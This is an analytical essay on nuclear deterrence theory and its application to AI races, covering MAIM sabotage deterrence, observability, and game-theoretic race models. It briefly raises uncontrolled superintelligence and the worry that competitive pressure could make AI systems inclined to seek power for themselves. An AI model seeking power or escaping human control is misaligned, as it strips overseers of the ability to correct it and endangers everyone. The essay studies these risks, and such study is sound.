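Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm is dangerous mainly if a government thinks it will lose its weapons by waiting, so forces that can survive an attack make both sides less hasty. Schelling concluded that keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents but make accidental war less likely.

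The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit this argument, since the United States had submarines that would have survived an attack, so its officers could take the time to check the warnings. The B-59 incident does not fit it, because Savitsky feared for his own submarine, and a secure Soviet arsenal elsewhere would not have made him safer.

Scott Sagan challenged the assumption that a state acts as a single decision-maker whose forces do what it chooses. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. For example, on 25 October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear. The alarm he raised set off the wrong signal at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to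 nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

Adding safeguards may help less than it seems to. Suppose each of two warning systems reports a false attack on one day in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. But if on one day in 10,000 a technician feeds the same test data into both, joint false warnings become about a hundred times as common. Sagan also found that military organisations learned little from accidents, because people who expected blame had reason to conceal them.

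Waltz replied to Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which they wrote together as a debate. He thought that fear of nuclear war makes soldiers and politicians unusually careful. He also thought that a country needs only a few surviving weapons to deter an attack, and that it can hide and guard them without a perfect organisation. He pointed out that half a century of organisational failures had not produced a nuclear war.

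How reassuring that record is depends on how many safeguards remained in each incident. In 1979, satellites and radars contradicted the false warning, and no American leader had to make a decision. On B-59, if Ketov was right, the last safeguards were one calm officer and a blocked stairway. Waltz's argument fits the 1979 false alarm much better than it fits B-59.

### What leaders believe and feel

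In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein challenged a different assumption, that attackers adjust their estimates when a defender makes a threat. They argued that leaders who badly need to act tend to persuade themselves that they will succeed. Khrushchev's colleague Anastas Mikoyan doubted that the missiles in Cuba could stay hidden, but Khrushchev went ahead. The missiles were already on their way when Kennedy warned publicly in September 1962 that such weapons would raise the gravest issues.

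Threats can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Lebow and Stein later argued that American missiles in Turkey and boasts of nuclear superiority had helped push Khrushchev into the gamble of deploying missiles in Cuba. Such pressure makes doing nothing look worse to a potential attacker.

Statistical researchers have pointed out that examples like these do not show how often deterrence fails. That is less reassuring for nuclear deterrence than for ordinary disputes, because a single failure between large nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people.

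The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin question whether people grasp the harm of nuclear war at all. In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they describe an experiment that presented nearly 3,000 American adults with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city as a way to end a ground war without further American deaths. Support was 31.6 per cent when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent when it would kill two million. When respondents saw both options side by side, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, but overall support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent.

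The victims in this experiment were foreigners whose government could not retaliate. The results are worrying for anyone who relies on moral restraint, but they are weaker evidence about deterrence, which depends on leaders' fear for their own cities.

### The Chinese ship

Slovic and Lin fear that AI will make such errors of judgment more dangerous, even with people nominally in charge. AI can give leaders false reports, or accurate ones faster than they can interpret them. In their example, an AI system correctly detects moving missile launchers, and a worried official suspects hostile preparations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also locates the danger in human decisions.

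An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how a false report can spread. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026). Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, which made them look like conventional analysis.

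Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, because China could have responded to a boarding with protests or sanctions, and nuclear use would have required much further escalation.

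As in 1979, false data reached people in a format they trusted. But in 1979 officers could use independent sensors to disprove the warning within minutes. Radar cannot show what is inside a ship's hold, so the only way to check the claim was to ask where it came from. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI output.

### How large was the yearly risk?

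If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one war in 80 years is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 55 per cent.

Eighty peaceful years would then be only slightly luckier than a coin toss. To find which risks the record rules out, let *p* be a constant yearly risk and ask when 80 years of peace would have less than a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ < 0.05, which gives *p* > 3.7 per cent.

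The record therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only constant yearly risks above about 3.7 per cent, and it provides little evidence for choosing between lower ones. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war is 45 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent and 92 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

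Researchers have tried to do better by breaking the path to war into steps. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a crisis like Cuba's, or 6 per cent a year, and one that did. He guessed that such a crisis had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, and that nuclear use had the same chance of leading to all-out war. Multiplying these gives

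0.06 × ⅓ × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler instead modelled how false alarms could lead to war between the United States and Russia. Senator Richard Lugar surveyed security experts in 2005, and in 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The last column of the table gives the survey answers as constant yearly risks.

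| Estimate | Event | Published figure | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's experts (2005) | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 29% in ten years | 3.4% |
| Hellman (2008) | All-out war after a crisis like Cuba's | 0.02–0.5% a year | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues (2013) | American–Russian war by mistake | 0.02–7% a year | 0.02–7% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (2024) | Nuclear weapons kill over ten million people | 5% by 2045 | 0.2% |
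| Its superforecasters (2024) | Nuclear weapons kill over ten million people | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A single terrorist bomb, for example, would count in Lugar's survey but not in Hellman's calculation. But the superforecasters and the experts answered the same question and still differed by a factor of five. Eighty years without nuclear war cannot show which group is right, because both gave risks far below 3.7 per cent.

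The risk also surely varied over time. Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even, without knowing about B-59 or the short-range warheads. His adviser McGeorge Bundy thought it might have been as high as one in a hundred. If Kennedy's lower figure was right and every other year carried a risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 80 years was about 62 per cent, and nearly all the risk came from the two weeks of the crisis. With Bundy's figure, the chance was about 91 per cent, and the other years combined carried more risk than the crisis.

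## Could threats of sabotage deter a dangerous AI project?

Nuclear deterrence is meant to stop countries from using weapons they already have. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries could also use threats to keep one another from building a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI. They predict that if a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

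### Why a rival's AI might threaten a state's survival

A country that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it could put the equivalent of a huge number of brilliant scientists to work on weapons. Its rivals might be unable to catch up, and might even lose the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the country loses control, the AI could endanger everyone, including people in countries that had no part in building it. A rival government can therefore conclude that the project is dangerous without guessing whether its builders will stay in control.

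In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answered several critics of the proposal. They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. This could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two countries are six months apart and the leader's research becomes ten times as fast. By the time the other country reaches the same point, the leader has done another five years' work at the old pace.

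James Fearon doubts that even this would let one nuclear power conquer another. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a defender could keep its weapons' controls off computer networks, and hide and move the weapons themselves. If he is right, a nuclear power that lost the race would probably keep its independence. But nuclear weapons would not deter an AI that nobody controlled, so his argument does not address the second danger. Karl Mueller of RAND adds in the same collection that beliefs matter more than the technical facts. A government that expected a rival's AI to disarm it might attack even if the AI could not do so.

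### What the regime involves

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of increasingly severe responses: spying, covert interference with a project, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities. Like Kahn's escalation ladder, the list gives leaders options between doing nothing and going to war. After a mild attack, the other side has a chance to stop, and the attacker can see whether it needs to do more.

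The authors also propose ways to make the regime more stable. Governments would tell one another which kinds of project they would not tolerate. They would build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. Inspections, eventually with the help of AI, would reduce the risk that someone attacks a data centre that is only running chatbots for the public.

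MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, its proponents expected it to become the default regime as governments recognised the danger, but nobody would expect the inspections and remote data centres to appear by default. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, criticise the original paper for blurring prediction and recommendation. The wording also changed between Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which announced the paper in March 2025 and says that states may preventively sabotage their rivals, and the version revised that April, which says that they may threaten sabotage as a deterrent.

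The difference matters because the prediction could come true while the policy failed. If China sabotaged an American project and the Americans carried on, states would be behaving much as the paper predicted, but the threat of sabotage would have failed to deter the Americans.

### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the two have little in common beyond the use of threats.

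| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | The development of superintelligence by one side |
| When the threatening state acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it destroys | The attacker's society | The project, at least at first |
| Kind of deterrence | Punishment | Mainly denial |
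| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The means of sabotage, until the project stops |
| What has to stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |

A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation because sabotage comes before the harm. A government whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by retaliating, whereas one that sabotages a project in time may save itself. But it has to act in time. A country with a secure second-strike capability can wait to see whether an attack is real. If a superintelligence could block further sabotage, a country that waited too long would lose its ability to respond. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from the fact that neither side could gain by striking first.

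Until then, both sides can keep threatening each other, because damage to one country's data centres would not disable its spies, hackers or missiles. But both are vulnerable only if both have projects they would hate to lose. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry, so it could threaten American projects without putting much of its own at risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two kinds of deterrence have different structures, but object to critics who judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, for instance, consider it a weakness that a victim may not know who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if no one can identify the saboteur.

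They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This is a better analogy than mutual assured destruction, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do. The Soviet bomb programme of the 1940s is a more troubling precedent. American leaders had good reason to fear it and were the only ones with nuclear weapons, but they didn't attack it. Covert sabotage is much less drastic than such an attack, so the precedent counts mostly against the most extreme measures under MAIM.

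### Can governments see how far a rival has got?

To know when to act, a government has to know what its rival's laboratories are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is harder than the MAIM paper suggests. Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are much easier to hide. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less money and equipment than comparable American ones. Senior American officials said it had surprised them.

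Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced models, some at several sites. Spying could also make matters worse, because a government that discovers a spy in its laboratory cannot easily tell whether he came to monitor the work or steal it.

A government can therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Even good intelligence would produce many such mistakes if real bids were rare. Suppose that there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making one, and that analysts would detect it 90 per cent of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other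 years. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32 per cent,

so about two out of three alarms would be false.

Each side also knows the other may act on a false alarm. Arnold fears this could lead both to strike early, much like Schelling's householder and burglar.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also think the threat of sabotage would help governments obtain inspections, which would improve visibility. The first reply is correct, but a false alarm is more dangerous if a government has already prepared an attack and promised to carry it out. The second runs into a problem that David Abecassis raised in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives only his own views. A government cannot threaten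 to punish something it cannot see, so it cannot use that threat to obtain the inspections it needs to see it.

Outsiders also learn less from counting chips as algorithms improve. If training an advanced model takes less computing power than they think, a government could do it in a smaller and less conspicuous building.

An alternative is to measure the models themselves, perhaps by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of about eight.

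But a model that predicts text well may not be able to do research or design weapons. Perplexity would also be of little use to a foreign spy agency, because measuring it requires access to the model, which a company may not have released or even announced. It could help two governments only after they had agreed to inspections.

### Where is the red line?

Even a government that could see everything in a rival's laboratories would have to decide what justified sabotage. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects that this would take months to produce a superintelligence and would be visible enough to disrupt.

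Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because automated researchers are among the last steps before superintelligence and a government that waits for them has almost no margin for error. A rival can also hand a little more of its research to AI each month, so that no single step seems worth a confrontation. Schelling described the same tactic in his example of a child who is told not to go in the water and wades in little by little.

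Drawing the line earlier creates other problems. A model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too, so a ban on dangerous abilities could cover most new models. Before training a model, developers cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities afterwards.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has yet taken down the American power grid. If a government goes further than its rival will tolerate, the rival can warn it with a small act of sabotage.

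Vague threats can work, but the power grid is a favourable example because everyone notices a blackout, whereas research is automated gradually and inside a company. Rivals may also have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, so its being intact doesn't show that the threat worked. Limiting the ban to "fully" automated research does help, because Schelling thought that limits hold best when they mark a difference in kind, such as the difference between a few people and none. But a company could comply by leaving one person in charge of a thousand AI systems doing the research, which would do little to reduce the danger.

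Abecassis would prefer to limit the manufacture of advanced chips or the number kept in one place, because outsiders can monitor both more easily. Such limits would delay many of the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, and they would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to give the same protection.

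### Would sabotage cause enough delay?

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work well enough to deter anyone. A country can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere, and it may learn to spread training across many sites or put the sites underground. Mazarr writes that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, too many for the other to hit without nuclear weapons. Abecassis reports that in war games he has seen, the two countries often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development altogether in a game.

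How useful a delay is depends on what the saboteur wants. If it wants to avoid falling too far behind, a delay may be enough. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so an attack that delayed American companies by six months would have closed the gap. If it wants to prevent anyone from building an uncontrollable AI, a six-month delay helps only if governments or researchers use the time.

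Deterring a project altogether is harder than delaying it. Suppose that a government values winning the race at 100, losing its project to sabotage at −20, and holding back while its rival does the same at 0. If *s* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, racing is worth

100 × (1 − *s*) − 20*s*,

which is less than 0 only if *s* is above 83 per cent. If the government suspects that its rival will carry on in secret, it might value holding back at −50. Racing is then the better choice even if sabotage is certain to succeed. As with other threats, deterrence requires a believable promise that a country that complies will be safe.

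Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, made a related objection. A state whose project is sabotaged loses no more than if it had given the project up, so it might as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's projects are very exposed to sabotage. Advanced training takes billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Many laboratories have weak security, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. Protecting all this would take a lot of time and effort and make the project less competitive. They add that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race, because spending on protection would leave less for research and the government's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a rival, but they partly concede that the threat of sabotage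 may not deter one.

Attacks in 2026 provide some evidence about how exposed data centres are. In March, during the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon announced six months later that it could not recover data held only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates, and that its operations in Bahrain were effectively offline. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that September that data centres in both countries were still out of service. Iran claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles in July, but nobody has confirmed this, and *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) notes that Amazon had been moving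 its operations out since early April.

In October, Ukrainian drones knocked offline several data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex (Collins, 2026, *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes*).

Drone attacks put some of Amazon's data centres out of action for at least six months, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that large data centres are vulnerable. But Amazon moved work to other regions, and customers lost their data for good only if they had no copy elsewhere. A developer can also keep copies of a finished model, so destroying a data centre would deprive it of computing power but not necessarily of the model. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Those who proposed MAIM hoped countries would avoid this kind of protection.

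Wildeford and Delaney had argued that most governments consider missile attacks on data centres unacceptable, so threats to carry them out would be hard to believe. The events of 2026 weaken that argument. But Iran and Ukraine were already fighting wars about other things, as Mueller had thought might happen, and neither was trying to stop a superintelligence. Their attacks are therefore weak evidence of whether a government would start a war to destroy an AI project, or abandon one because it feared an attack.

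### Could sabotage lead to nuclear war?

A serious attack on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotage was too dangerous. MAIM would then fail because the United States had deterred China from carrying it out.

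If China went ahead with sabotage anyway, the risk would depend on how drastic the sabotage had to be. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine that AI has made laboratories very good at keeping out spies and hackers. Missiles might then be the only threat left. A government that wrongly suspected its rival of training an advanced model in a particular building would have to ignore the suspicion or risk a nuclear war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that misunderstandings become likely.

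How much risk a government would accept to stop a rival's project depends on what it thinks superintelligence can do. Suppose the government values the present situation at 0 and a nuclear war at −90, and that an attack would stop the project unless it led to war. If the government expects a rival with superintelligence to dominate it completely, an outcome it values at −60, attacking is better than waiting as long as the chance of nuclear war is below 60/90, or 67 per cent. If it agrees with Fearon that its nuclear weapons would still protect it, it might value the rival's success at only −10, and the limit drops to 11 per cent. The belief that makes a threat of sabotage credible would therefore also lead a government to accept a high risk of war.

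Hendrycks and Khoja think that racing to superintelligence creates a danger of escalation with or without MAIM. They expect frightened governments to attack one another's projects anyway, and argue that agreed limits, inspections and a gradual series of responses would make this less chaotic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that an unrestrained race would also make nuclear war more likely, but say they cannot tell whether the race or MAIM carries the greater risk.

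They do not rule out deterrence, particularly if a catastrophe seemed imminent, because even a temporary delay could give researchers time to make AI safer. But they doubt deterrence would last, since better algorithms and hardware would eventually let developers do without large data centres. They also worry that governments competing under such a regime would want AI systems good at overpowering a rival, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power for themselves.

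The reply that racing is dangerous anyway is strongest if the alternative to MAIM is an unrestrained race. It is much weaker against Mazarr's alternative, in which governments promise not to attack one another's AI projects and make their own societies harder to disrupt.

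## Would rival AI programmes be stable without sabotage threats?

Secure retaliation removes most of the incentive for nuclear powers to strike first. If governments gave up sabotage, as Mazarr wants, something else would have to keep them from rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Fear of the technology itself might restrain them, because a government that thinks an unsafe AGI could ruin everyone has a strong reason not to deploy one.

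### Why fear of disaster might not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear has no effect once a race is under way. He begins with a nuclear case for comparison. Let *V* be the value of a successful first strike, π the chance that the strike disarms the rival, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not. *I* is the sunk cost of the investment, which here means whatever the attacker spends on the attack and cannot get back. A country that waits is safe and gets 0, so striking is worthwhile only if

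*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 10, π is 50 per cent and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 120. Raising *D* to 1,000 raises the threshold to 1,020. Protecting the rival's weapons also raises the threshold, which is essentially Wohlstetter's case for shelters. With *D* at 100, cutting π to 10 per cent raises it to 1,000.

In the AI race, π is the chance that the AGI is safe. The country that deploys first pays *I* and wins *V* if the AGI is safe. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer *D*. A country that waits while its rival deploys wins nothing and still suffers *D* if the rival's AGI is unsafe. Deploying first is therefore better than waiting when

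π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > −(1 − π)*D*.

The damage is the same on both sides and cancels out, which leaves *V* > *I*/π. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 20, however bad the disaster is.

With a prize of 50, deploying is worth (0.5 × 50) − (0.5 × 100) − 10 = −35 and letting the rival deploy is worth −50, so a rational government deploys even though it expects to lose. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 20 to 120, but if *D* rises to 1,000, it runs from 20 to 1,020.

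Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. With *D* at 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 10. That is enough to cover the cost, so the government would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not by itself stop the race, and might accelerate it.

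### Does the winner have to take everything?

The two cases differ because Tan assumes that if a country waits, its nuclear rival will do nothing but its AI rival will deploy. If the AI rival also waited, waiting would be worth 0 and the threshold would be 120, as in the nuclear case. Conversely, a nuclear power that expects an attack has much less reason to wait, as in Schelling's model of surprise attack. Tan defends his assumption about the AI rival by saying that he is modelling the end of a race, when each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

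But a government would rush out a system with an even chance of causing ruin only if coming second were almost as bad. The result therefore depends on the first country gaining a decisive and lasting lead. Tan allows for a smaller lead by giving the loser a share *S* of the prize, which changes the threshold to *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π). A share of 30 per cent raises the threshold only from 20 to 50, and the suicide region disappears when the share reaches about 45 per cent. A country would therefore still race if it expected a modest share after losing, but not if it expected to catch up soon.

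There are several reasons to expect the second country to catch up, or at least to remain secure. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a major discovery needs testing, and a new weapon needs factories, so an advantage in AI might take years to become an advantage in power. Spies might also steal the leader's methods. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons might still protect the loser.

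These arguments are weaker if an intelligence recursion makes the lead grow quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That is a reason to be uncertain rather than to expect a decisive lead, but governments will act on what they believe. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it recommended more aggressive responses.

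Rendall and colleagues also see little public sign that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They note that the United States has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. They warn that China might start racing if it came to believe American claims that a race had begun.

Tan's remedies all change the payoffs. Countries could agree in advance to share the winner's gains. A regulator could make developers post a deposit and forfeit it if they deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. However, the deposit would have to be 2*D* to remove the suicide region, which Tan admits nobody could pay. Inspections would ease a race while the rival was far behind, but might make that rival speed up once they revealed that the leader was nearly finished.

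### When would both sides hold back?

RAND's race model has two identical countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the first country to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both also pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. Two countries that make the same choice have an equal chance of winning, while one that develops normally against an accelerating rival wins with a lower probability *x*. Neither gains by breaking a mutual pause (here, a joint return to the normal pace) when

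(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30 per cent. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 80 = 16. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. If *c* is 20, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will lose *c* either way and can still gain 16. As in Tan's model, *c* cancels out. Both models give the same best response to a rival who is already racing, but in RAND's model two countries that trust each other might never start.

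Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, *C* what each country earns in that round if both hold back, and *F* what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one policy throughout, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With *c* at 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, it has to earn 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start, since a company that releases better models sooner will often earn more.

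Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more optimistic about a moratorium on superintelligence. Their players are a front-runner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both sides *C*. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

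*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. The table gives the results for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1.

| Cost of a catastrophe, relative to the value of a safe win | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
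| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever each expects |

In the last row, a state would pause even against a rival that was racing, which seems to contradict Tan. It would do so because "pausing" in this model means developing slowly with perfect safety. A state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of beating an equal rival that races, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. If pausing meant stopping altogether, the state would face the same 15 per cent risk whether or not it joined the race, so the harm from a catastrophe would again cancel out of its decision. A mutual halt could still hold, but if the status quo is worth no more than losing, this would require a catastrophe to be at least 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as bad as a safe win is good.

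The model also shows why a large lead may not help stability. A front-runner with a 90 per cent chance of winning an even contest would pause against a racing laggard once *C* passed about 1. The laggard would keep racing until *C* reached 3.7, because its best chance to overtake comes when the front-runner pauses.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. They also cite the international summits and AI safety institutes that followed experts' warnings in 2023. But most official actions date from 2023 and 2024, and in September 2026 President Trump was still saying that whoever wins AI wins.

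At RAND, Root (2026) modelled the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and found that both would choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play, which can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model, made the rivalry worse in Root's. The prospects improved only when Root added accumulating dangers to both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

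### Can a leader promise not to abuse its lead?

If a decisive lead is possible, the leading state might reassure its rival by showing that it would not use the lead to conquer the rival or overthrow its government. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model this as a game between the United States, which is ahead, and an adversary that does not know whether American leaders are restrained or aggressive. The United States first sends a costly signal, and the adversary then decides whether to attack. If it does not, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

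Both sides get a payoff of 0 if there is neither war nor exploitation. War lowers each side's payoff by *c*. Exploitation lowers the adversary's payoff by more than *c* and raises that of an aggressive United States by *V*. The adversary can safely wait if breaking the promise would lower the United States' payoff by at least *V*, because even an aggressive government would then keep it.

A government cannot signal restraint by spending money in advance, because an aggressive government has more to gain from being left alone and would pay at least as readily as a restrained one. A promise of restraint needs a penalty that comes later, and only if the government breaks its word. A damaged reputation would be such a penalty, but a country that dominated the world might not care about it.

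American leaders may also be replaced, or power may change them. The adversary should wait only if it thinks the chance that the United States would dominate it is lower than the expected harm from attacking divided by the harm from domination. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the adversary values domination at −60 and nuclear war at −90. If an attack carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, its expected harm is 9, so the adversary should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 15 per cent (9/60).

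That standard is demanding if American dominance is certain, but an adversary will probably doubt that it is. If the adversary sees a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it and a 40 per cent chance that American leaders would abuse it, the overall risk of abuse is 8 per cent. Modest reassurance might then be enough.

Patell and Guest suggest training American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more control over covert action and first strikes. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips would be a hostage in Schelling's sense. But a country with a decisive advantage might be able to take the chips back by force, or might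 no longer need them. It would also be difficult to prove that the United States had no secret AI system that lacked the safeguards.

### Riding out the race

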